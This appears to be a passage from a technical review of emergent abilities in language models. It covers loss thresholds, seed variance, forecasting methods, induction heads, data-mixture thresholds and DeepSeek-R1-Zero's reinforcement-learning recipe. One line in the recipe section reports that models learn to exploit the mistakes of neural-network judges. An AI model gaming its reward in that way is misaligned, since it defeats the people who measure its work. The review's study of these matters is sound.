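Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Scores rose steadily as the loss fell on eight benchmarks, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11 per cent (as a geometric mean). Two of the four, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, consist of multiple-choice exam questions. The others are GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and its Chinese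 translation. Du and colleagues suspect that these tasks have a threshold because they are harder.

A threshold in the loss implies a threshold in size, but one that moves. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞, N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears once the loss falls below η, the smallest model that has it will have

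N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Suppose that η is 2.2, α is 0.25 and L∞ is 1.7. If the developers train on more text and this lowers L∞ to 1.6, the difference in the brackets grows from 0.5 to 0.6, and the threshold size falls by about half. The ability now "emerges" in a much smaller model because of a decision about how long to train.

To answer the metric objection, Du and colleagues rescored their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability assigned to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, began to improve earlier. This does not show that the jump comes from the metric, because a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting any better at identifying correct answers. On four-option questions, with squared errors summed over all the options, a model that always assigns 100 per cent to A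 scores 1.5 on average. A model that always assigns 25 per cent to each option scores 0.75, although its output doesn't depend on the question either. On both benchmarks, the models did better than 0.75 only after they had passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues raise the same objection to the smooth LaMDA curves from 2023. From the size of the published Brier scores, they infer that the scores were averaged over the answer options, which would put chance between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on the task. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance, and the smaller models improved steadily because they spread probability more evenly across the options. The inference is a guess about someone else's calculation, but it weakens the most direct evidence that the metric causes jumps on multiple-choice tasks.

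The evidence for the threshold has gaps too. Du and colleagues tested partial credit on only two benchmarks, both of the same type. They did not rescore the word problems, where a model gets credit only for the right final answer and the all-or-nothing effect should be strong. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) add some support in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, where they also found emergence on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they scored models by probability. Du and colleagues' results still show a bend in the curve rather than a leap, with scores rising gradually as loss falls below 2.2.

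The figure of 2.2 is also of little use to other developers, because loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Loss is a good way to compare models only when they share a training recipe. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from six families on six hard benchmarks. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave an average correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking by benchmark score, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

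### Training runs that differ only by chance

Before training starts, a program fills the network with random numbers and usually shuffles the training text. Both depend on a number called the random seed. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so a graph of scores against model size normally shows results from one seed at each size.

This can itself create a jump. For example, a company could train 100 models at each of five sizes, with only the seeds differing within each size, and every model might either master addition and score 100 or fail and score 0.

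| Parameters | Models that master addition | Average score | Score of the one model the company trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 of 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 billion | 30 of 100 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 billion | 50 of 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 8 billion | 70 of 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 16 billion | 90 of 100 | 90 | 100 |

The average score across seeds rises smoothly with model size, although each individual model either can add or can't. A company that trained one model per size would report that addition emerges at 8 billion parameters. With other seeds, it might have reported that addition emerges at 2 billion, or that the score rose, fell and rose again as size increased.

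Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in real networks. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters: models that could handle the longer sums and models that mostly could not. As model size increased, the most common score jumped, but the share of models scoring above 20 per cent rose mostly gradually, as did the average score within that group.

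There was also a true threshold. With fewer than three layers, no seed produced a model that could handle the longer sums. At three layers, a cluster of successful models suddenly appeared, but most models succeeded only at sizes well above that. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have put the minimum too high.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters. They replaced it with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously as a model improves, and the clusters remained. This is a fair test of the metric objection, because if exact match had merely hidden gradual improvement in all the models, their losses should have spread out evenly instead of splitting into two groups.

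Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took two finished models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced part of the final layers with random numbers and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this with 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the smaller models' scores fell into two groups, one near zero and one at 25 per cent or more. The larger models all scored around chance or above. The loss on the correct answers also formed clusters, but the loss on the training text did not.

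Most of the split, however, was between models that had relearned the multiple-choice answer format, a modest ability, and models that had not. Chance on MMLU is 25 per cent, and the models near zero had failed to produce valid answers. The experiment also repeats only the last part of training, so it does not show how much a large model's abilities would vary if its developers retrained it from scratch.

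A third experiment shows that larger models can become more consistent without becoming correct. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a simpler one based on word order. Most three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on sentences where the rules gave different questions, because they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had settled on the word-order rule.

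Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a public family of models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting 9 after seeing the numbers from 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds.

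The answer is a single token, so multiplying many probabilities together cannot explain a jump. Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct token, which gives partial credit. That probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the rise happened within about 0.7 per cent of the training.

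They traced the change to attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. Around the time of the jump, some heads began to focus on the previous token and others on the matching place in the first sequence. The researchers then copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint from just before the jump and changed nothing else. This recovered most of the improvement. A specific internal change had therefore produced the new ability, which is stronger evidence than the shape of a curve.

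Baherwani and colleagues think such jumps are compatible with smooth scaling laws. If a model learns many small skills, each suddenly but at a different time, the average loss over all text will still fall smoothly. Their evidence comes from very simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open whether more sophisticated abilities arise in the same way.

These results partly support both sides. Those who believed in jumps were right that a single model can gain an ability abruptly, and that scoring with partial credit does not always give advance warning. Their critics were right to distrust a threshold based on one curve. OpenAI's published GPT-3 scores came from one model per size, so they cannot show whether a second 13-billion-parameter model would have been as bad at addition as the first.

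### Forecasting from models that score near zero

Wei and colleagues inferred from their definition that nobody could predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If all the small models score close to zero, curves that start to rise at very different model sizes will fit those scores equally well.

The most successful way around this problem so far comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They gave small models enough help to begin succeeding on the test, measured how scores depended on both help and compute, and used that relationship to predict what a larger model would score without help. They tried three kinds of help: showing the model the first part of a worked solution, showing it the whole solution with some words blanked out, and having a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the choice of each token.

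In its simplest form, their formula is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of the compute (to base 10), H is the amount of help and the βs come from the fit. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Help and compute can substitute for each other in this formula. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, for example, raising H by 0.5 would improve accuracy as much as training with about 30 times the compute. Once the researchers know this exchange rate, they can set H to zero and read off the forecast.

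The researchers tested the method on Delphi, a public series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. On the GSM8K word problems, every model below 10²² FLOPs scored 2 per cent or less without seeing any of the solution. When the models could see half the words of the solution, all but the very smallest scored above 7 per cent. The researchers then used the version of the method that uses a stronger model, and only Delphi models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, to forecast the largest model's score. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true figure, 25.9 per cent. A curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points.

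Ordinary forecasts for other model families were sometimes much worse. An ordinary forecast based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest would solve nearly all the problems in a mathematics competition. The largest model solved 12 per cent, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 percentage points. Across all families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

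Random seeds also affected the Delphi forecasts. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra models so that most compute budgets had three seeds. The average error was 3.3 points with the extra models, compared with 10.2 points using only the original seed at each budget. Some of the apparent unpredictability of emergent abilities may therefore come from developers training only one model at each size.

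Hints also revealed differences between models that a standard partial-credit measure, the loss on the correct solutions, missed. The researchers tried to rank seven models that scored between 1.7 and 3.0 per cent on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Ranking them by loss did no better than chance. One attempt per question with hints was about as informative as six without.

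The large models already existed when the method was tested, so the tests reconstructed known results rather than forecasting unknown ones. The main comparison left out cases where every model in a family scored zero, so it does not show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Of the model families tested, only Delphi was a true series with one training recipe. The most important limit is that the method needs a correct worked solution to every problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect benchmarks with such solutions to become harder to build as models improve.

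Snell and colleagues had used a similar idea two years earlier, with practice in place of hints. They finetuned weak models, meaning that they trained them further on examples of the task, and found that the models then began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than they would have without this training. More examples moved the threshold further. They described the threshold by

E(D) = k (log D)^a + C

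where D is the number of training examples and k, a and C are fitted constants. To predict when a model would succeed from a few examples in its prompt, they set D to that small number. On four benchmarks, their estimates came within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in units of loss. In some cases they could predict emergence in models with up to four times the compute, a much shorter reach than the thousandfold gap in the Delphi test.

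Patel and colleagues give a model an expert's solution, so that even weak models can be tested without having to solve the problem. At each token, they record how highly the model ranked the expert's choice, how uncertain it was and several other quantities. They turn these into 80 measures and learn which combination best matches the scores on known benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the combination's ranking of the 18 models had an average correlation of 0.81 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on web text. When they used such measures to predict scores later in training, with up to 18 times the compute, the error was about half that of existing methods. The models' probabilities contained the information needed for these predictions, but the researchers had to combine several measures to extract it.

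### When an ordinary forecast can be trusted

Extrapolation is difficult even when small models score above chance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie and colleagues re-examined results from two earlier projects and concluded that "more often than not" a task had no predictable scaling law. Scores on some tasks fell before they rose, while others showed no trend or improved suddenly. Changing the training text, or the text used to measure the loss, could alter the pattern, so a law that held in one laboratory might fail in another. The conclusion applies to the methods in use at the time, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods might overcome the problem.

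Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that much of the difficulty in forecasting scores on multiple-choice tests comes from the wrong options. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because a model misses a question whenever it gives any single wrong option a higher probability than the right one. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every option on every question, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not know whether that is feasible.

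*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces simple formulas with a neural network that learns from the training histories of public models how scores tend to develop. Its predictions on 66 tasks were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network relies partly on a model's earlier scores, so its low average error does not show that it can predict an ability while those scores are still flat.

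*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) says scaling laws are much noisier for task scores than for loss. But it cites research in which accuracy followed a simple power law because the researchers had kept the training setup consistent.

The best-known forecast of this kind is OpenAI's for GPT-4. Before training finished, the company used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a selection of short programming problems from a test called HumanEval. The prediction was close, and unlike the forecasts with hints, it was made before anyone had seen the model's results.

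The GPT-4 forecast succeeded partly because people had chosen a suitable test and designed the training so that small models would be a good guide to large ones. GPT-4's other abilities may therefore not have been as predictable.

A developer that wants warning of a dangerous skill has to decide in advance which skill to test, and most of the newer methods also require examples of how to perform it. For tasks that take many steps, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting a weaker model finish it. They consider this especially worthwhile for safety tests but have not yet tried the method on any.

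## How choices about training data decide when an ability appears

Forecasts from small models to large ones work best when developers keep the training recipe fixed. When researchers deliberately changed the recipe, the same ability appeared, disappeared, or developed many times earlier or later. These experiments show that an ability can be both emergent and designed, although people who argue over the word "emergent" often treat the two as opposites. Developers set the conditions for the ability even when they don't expect it.

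Most of this work is about in-context learning, in which a model uses the text in its prompt to make better predictions. Few-shot prompting depends on this ability, which is the one Bommasani and colleagues called emergent in GPT-3.

### A circuit that copies

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) traced part of this ability to a small circuit in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. The circuit finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what followed it. Baherwani and colleagues later saw the same kind of circuit form in Pythia.

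The opening of the first Harry Potter book mentions "the Dursleys" several times, and the models in the study split the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When the text reaches "urs" again, the circuit works as follows:

1. At the earlier occurrence, an attention head in a lower layer has added a record of the preceding token, "urs", to the model's internal representation of "leys".
2. A head in a higher layer, the induction head, looks for earlier tokens whose record matches the current token. It finds "leys".
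3. The induction head copies "leys" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The rule works for any tokens, including ones that never occurred together in training. Researchers therefore detect induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence twice in a row and checking which heads, during the repeat, attend to the token that followed the current one the first time.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. In models with more than one layer, the difference stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and remained there. At 0.4, a model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the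 500th position as at the 50th. The final difference was similar across models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covers perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of a large model's training.

The models also became much better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Learning more English in general would not explain why they got worse there.

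Timing alone cannot show that the heads caused the improvement, since both could have resulted from, for example, the model learning to combine its layers. The circuit normally needs two layers, because the induction head uses information written by a lower layer, and one-layer models never acquired much in-context learning. To test whether the heads were the cause, Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could match each token together with the one before it. One-layer models then acquired the ability as well, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models made up only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not run this removal test on their largest models, so for those the link remains a correlation.

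Later work on small networks supports the causal reading. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also reports a sudden fall in loss as the circuit forms. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal transformer with 19 variables, in which the three that make up an induction head grew largest. When the researchers trained only those three, the head formed slightly sooner.

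However, predicting later tokens better and learning a task from examples are different abilities. Copying a name helps with prediction, but translating a sentence after seeing three translations may need something else. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) note in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that Yin and Steinhardt found a different set of heads responsible for few-shot learning.

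### Settings that move the threshold

Aoyama and colleagues wanted to predict when induction heads would form. They trained small models on a billion tokens of English web text and varied two settings. The context size, C, is the number of tokens that the model can see at once. The batch size, B, is the number of passages that it processes before each update of its parameters. The number of training tokens before the heads formed was roughly

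N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

which gives the following results for three combinations.

| Batch size | Context size | Training tokens before the heads form | Updates before the heads form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 21 million | 10,200 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 million | 2,800 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 407 million | 780 |

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and the results were similar when the researchers repeated some runs with other random seeds. The number of parameters, from 50 million to 7 billion, made no significant difference. This ability therefore appears abruptly, but the point at which it appears depends on two settings that developers normally choose for speed and cost, not on model size.

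The heads did not form at all within the billion tokens when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30 per cent of the passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. In either case, the model's context seldom contained a pattern worth copying.

### Text that makes context useful

Repetition also mattered in an earlier experiment that used no language. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character that the model had to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels in its parameters. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could find its label in the sequence instead.

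To see which strategy a model had learned, the researchers showed it two characters it had never seen and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random. Only a model that looked up the answer could beat 50 per cent. Models did better on this test and memorised less when more of their training sequences were bursty. Burstiness was not enough by itself. With nine in ten sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the researchers raised the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer.

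Large language models can both learn in context and memorise, but most of the models Chan and colleagues trained learned one at the expense of the other. They got both abilities in a single model by making some characters much more common than others in the training data. The character frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the item with rank x is proportional to 1/x^a. When a was 0, all characters were equally common and the models relied only on in-context learning. At high values of a, the models memorised the most common characters and lost in-context learning. At a = 1, they did both well. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipf distribution, with an exponent of about 1.

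The architecture mattered as well. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, never beat chance on the same data, although they had as many parameters as the transformers. In-context learning seems to depend on the developers' choices of architecture and text, and also on the statistics of human language, which nobody designed.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, tested a similar idea on real text. They looked for pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". To find them, they checked whether training a model on one phrase improved its prediction of the other. They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6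 billion parameters) on the damaged text. Few-shot accuracy was 51 per cent lower than in models that received clean text. Damaging the same number of tokens at random lowered it by only 2 per cent. The effect persisted when the researchers left out literal repetitions, so it involves more than copying.

This experiment shows that developers can take the ability away, but it is weaker evidence of where the ability came from, because the models had already learned from clean text before the random endings taught them that such patterns were unreliable. Chen and colleagues chose this method because training models from scratch would have cost too much.

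The reason that repetition speeds up learning may also explain why the ability appears suddenly. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a simplified network that must find the one relevant token in a sequence and transform it correctly. At first the network spreads its attention evenly, so in a sequence of T tokens the relevant one receives only 1/T of it, and the network learns the transformation very slowly. Until it has learned some of the transformation, attending more closely to the right token brings almost no improvement. Progress on each part then speeds up the other, and a long plateau ends in a rapid fall in loss. The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to

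T√d / B

where d is the number of values that represent each token and B is now the number of times that the relevant token appears in the sequence. Doubling the repetition halves the wait.

The exponents differed in a standard two-layer transformer, but longer sequences still slowed learning and repetition still sped it up. Zucchet and colleagues also tried a task that an induction head can solve, in which the model sees a list of paired symbols and must complete one of the pairs. Doubling the number of pairs made the ability take almost five times as long to appear. Repeating the relevant pair within a sequence made it appear up to four times sooner, and making some symbols more common across the training set made it appear up to twice as soon. With too much repetition, models could learn shortcuts, such as giving the most frequent answer, that failed on sequences without repetition.

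These results concern when an ability appears during training. Researchers found most of the famous jumps by comparing finished models of different sizes, and Zucchet and colleagues leave open how those jumps relate to the ones seen during training.

### A threshold in the mixture

Developers also decide how much of each kind of text to include. In OLMo 2, an open family of models, over 95 per cent of the pretraining tokens came from the web and less than 0.1 per cent from Wikipedia. Gu, Lyu and colleagues varied such proportions in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) and found thresholds in both the mixture and model size. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with educational web pages. They then asked the trained models to complete sentences about these people.

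A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, recalled almost nothing from the biographies in its training text when they made up between 10 and 25 per cent of it. Above 30 per cent, its accuracy began to climb. A model with 410 million parameters was given biographies of four times as many people. Its accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30 per cent of the text and about 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent. When the researchers fixed the mixture and increased the size of the model, accuracy also stayed near zero and then rose quickly to more than 60 per cent. The loss on new text of the same kind changed abruptly too, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the jumps.

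When biographies made up 20 per cent of the training data, the researchers trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, or about 3,000 passes over each biography, but its accuracy was still near zero.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of allocation. A model can store only a limited amount of information, and training favours whatever reduces the average loss most. Let r be the share of biographies in the mixture and p the frequency of each fact within them. Storing one more bit about these facts lowers the average loss by rp. If the loss on web text follows a scaling law of the form E + A/M^α, where M is the capacity that the model already devotes to web text, one more bit about web text lowers the average loss by

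(1 − r) αA / M^(α+1)

The return on using capacity for web text shrinks as M grows. A small model therefore does best to use all its capacity for web text. In a large enough model, the return falls below rp, and the biographies become the better use of additional capacity. Because all the biographical facts are equally common, they become worth learning at the same model size, so accuracy jumps.

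The formula implies that the minimum frequency at which a model can learn a rare fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). The researchers tested this with biographies that ranged from common to rare and measured an exponent of 1.15, compared with the predicted 1.28. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

The theory also suggests that removing some of the biographies could help. The researchers removed half of them at random and kept the total share of biographical text the same, so the model trained on each remaining biography more often. The 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37 per cent. When they kept 62.5 per cent of the biographies, accuracy was still near zero. With real biographies from Wikipedia, adding the main facts in a compressed format increased the number of facts a model learned by up to 20 times.

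The thresholds found for the simple task of recalling a birthplace also appeared when the researchers mixed in worked examples of calculating the slope of a line. Ordinary training text is much less uniform than either dataset. Its facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so a model would cross their thresholds at different sizes, and its overall score might rise smoothly. Gu and colleagues still expect individual facts to have thresholds.

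### Many abilities or one?

Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that most of the reported abilities are uses of a single one, in-context learning. They tested 18 models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks, separating the effect of examples in the prompt from that of instruction tuning, a form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of the tasks, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The other two tested knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that larger models score higher mainly because they are better at in-context learning, which instruction tuning makes easier to use.

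Rogers and Luccioni cite this finding by Lu and colleagues as evidence against abilities that do not come from the training data. The finding rules out counting each rise in a few-shot score as a separate new skill, at least for the models tested. But in-context learning would still be an ability that nobody trained for, and it can form abruptly.

A near-random score on prompts without examples does not prove that a model lacks a skill, because the model may not have answered in the expected form. Zhao and colleagues saw this problem in some of their retrained Qwen2.5 models. It is less serious for models already tuned to follow instructions.

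The study also tested only models from 2023 or earlier. According to the survey, its findings may not apply to later systems such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used rewards to improve the models' reasoning. High scores from those systems do not refute Lu and colleagues, who did not test them, but researchers would have to repeat the controls on those systems before extending the conclusion to them.

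### Control without foresight

Developers who adapt a mostly English model to another language usually mix some English into the new training text, often so that the model doesn't get worse at English. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found that including English can also affect whether an ability appears in the new language. They trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one on Basque text alone and the other on a mix of 80 per cent Basque and 20 per cent English. Both became about equally good at predicting Basque. On multiple-choice tests in Basque, the copy that received English suddenly improved by 8 percentage points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar jump.

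The damage had happened much earlier. The researchers tested in-context learning with puzzles that contained no words, such as inferring from examples that the answer is always the largest of three numbers. Without English in the training data, the model's score fell almost to zero in the first few steps and only partly recovered. Including English during the first 10 per cent of training was enough to prevent this. The effect was smaller for the newer Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, where English improved the Basque test results by only about one point.

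Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, but all their models were trained on the same mixture of data. The two copies of Llama 2 were trained on data that differed in one component, and their loss on Basque text did not reflect the difference in their abilities.

The jump in the Basque scores was sudden, and nobody had trained the model for it directly, so it fits the usual meanings of "emergent". It also depended on an ingredient that developers had been adding for another reason. Krakauer and colleagues observe that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because engineers aim for the behaviour they get. In pretraining, developers aim for a low loss. They choose the recipe deliberately, but it can produce abilities they did not aim for.

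Researchers often learn what causes an ability only after it has appeared. OpenAI released GPT-3 two years before Olsson and colleagues published their study of induction heads. Developers now have some idea which settings to change to make those heads form earlier, or not at all, but few other abilities are as well understood.

Testing a recipe on a small model first may not help. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's results on a narrow kind of text may give little or no indication of what a larger one will learn. This could matter for safety if developers tried to keep a model from learning dangerous facts by making them rare in the training text. A proportion that worked for a small model might fail for one ten times as large.

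## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning learned from rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that had learned to write long chains of reasoning, check its own work and start again when it went wrong. DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of these behaviours after pretraining. Instead, a program scored its answers to problems, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, wrote that the model "naturally emerges with" powerful reasoning behaviours. Nature published a revised version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

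DeepSeek trained the model directly for correct answers but did not specify how it should reach them. Researchers have debated ever since whether the rewards created new reasoning abilities or reinforced ones the pretrained model already had.

### The recipe

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers would normally train such a model on worked solutions next. Guo and colleagues skipped this because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Each of the 10,400 training steps then worked roughly as follows:

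1. The program took 32 problems with checkable answers and put each into a template. The template describes an assistant that first thinks through a question and then answers it, with tags around each part.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem.
3. The program gave each answer two equally weighted rewards. One was for being correct, such as matching the known number or passing a set of software tests. The other was for putting the reasoning inside the right tags.
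4. An algorithm compared each answer with the others in its group and adjusted the model's parameters to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If the G answers to a problem earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct and that the format rewards are all equal. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

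Training then maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model gives to answer i, divided by the probability the model gave it when writing it. Raising ρᵢ for a good answer improves the total only up to 1 + ε, which discourages large changes at once. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy. DeepSeek gave D a weight, β, of only 0.001 and replaced the copy every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an answer is going, while GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

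### The reported rise

The main test was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. Human competitors average 37.8 per cent. The 77.9 per cent figure comes from the revised paper; DeepSeek reported 71.0 per cent in January 2025.

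The base model's training text extended to July 2024, after the competition, so it could have included the problems. Guo and colleagues removed text that shared ten-word sequences with their tests, about six million documents in mathematics alone, but acknowledge that paraphrases could have remained. Leaked solutions would not fully explain the rise, since the base model was trained on the same text and scored 15.6 per cent. They might explain some of it if the rewards made partly memorised solutions easier to retrieve.

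The answers also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. While solving one algebra problem, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. Guo and colleagues use "aha moment" for a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait", which they take as a sign of its "self-evolution".

Guo and colleagues attribute the longer reasoning solely to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", but they also describe an external modification. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an answer, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that both accuracy and length jumped as a result. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. This last increase came at about the same time as the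 new limit, but they did not test whether the limit contributed to it.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a similar jump. When the researchers raised the limit on answer length from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the average answer grew from 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55 to 62 per cent.

DeepSeek's other evidence of growing reflection is that the total count of ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "however", rose five- to sevenfold during training. Longer answers will contain more of these words even if the style stays the same. On a different set of problems, other researchers found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were about eight times as long as the base model's. If the answers that DeepSeek counted had grown as much, the words would have become no more frequent per page. The rise in "wait" is better evidence of growing reflection,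 because the word was so rare at first.

### What people chose

The reward formula contains no term for self-checking, but people made many decisions that affected whether self-checking would appear and whether it would earn a reward:

- **The base model.** DeepSeek says its pretraining text contained a large amount of written-out reasoning. The text also included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add deliberately.
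- **The problems.** DeepSeek collected 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check.
- **The reward rules.** The researchers used fixed checks for reasoning problems. They avoided neural networks as judges because models learn to exploit such judges' mistakes.
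- **The template.** It told the model to reason before answering, and the format reward enforced this. The model therefore didn't discover that it should write out its reasoning, although nobody specified what the reasoning should contain.
- **The length limit.** The researchers decided how long an answer could be and when to raise the limit.

The template can also change how large the improvement looks. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on five sets of problems. It averaged 33.1 per cent when given only the question and 7.9 per cent with DeepSeek's template. After reinforcement learning on a suitable set of questions, it reached about 40 per cent with either prompt. That is about five times the starting score with the template, but only about a fifth higher than the starting score without it. Liu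 and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from repairing the damage done by an unsuitable template.

### Habits from before the rewards

Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 mathematics problems. They counted a response as self-reflection only if it contained a phrase from a list, such as "check again", and a second language model also judged it to be self-reflection. Before any reinforcement learning, the base model produced a fair number of these responses. Some of its answers contained "Aha!" or "Wait, I'm overthinking".

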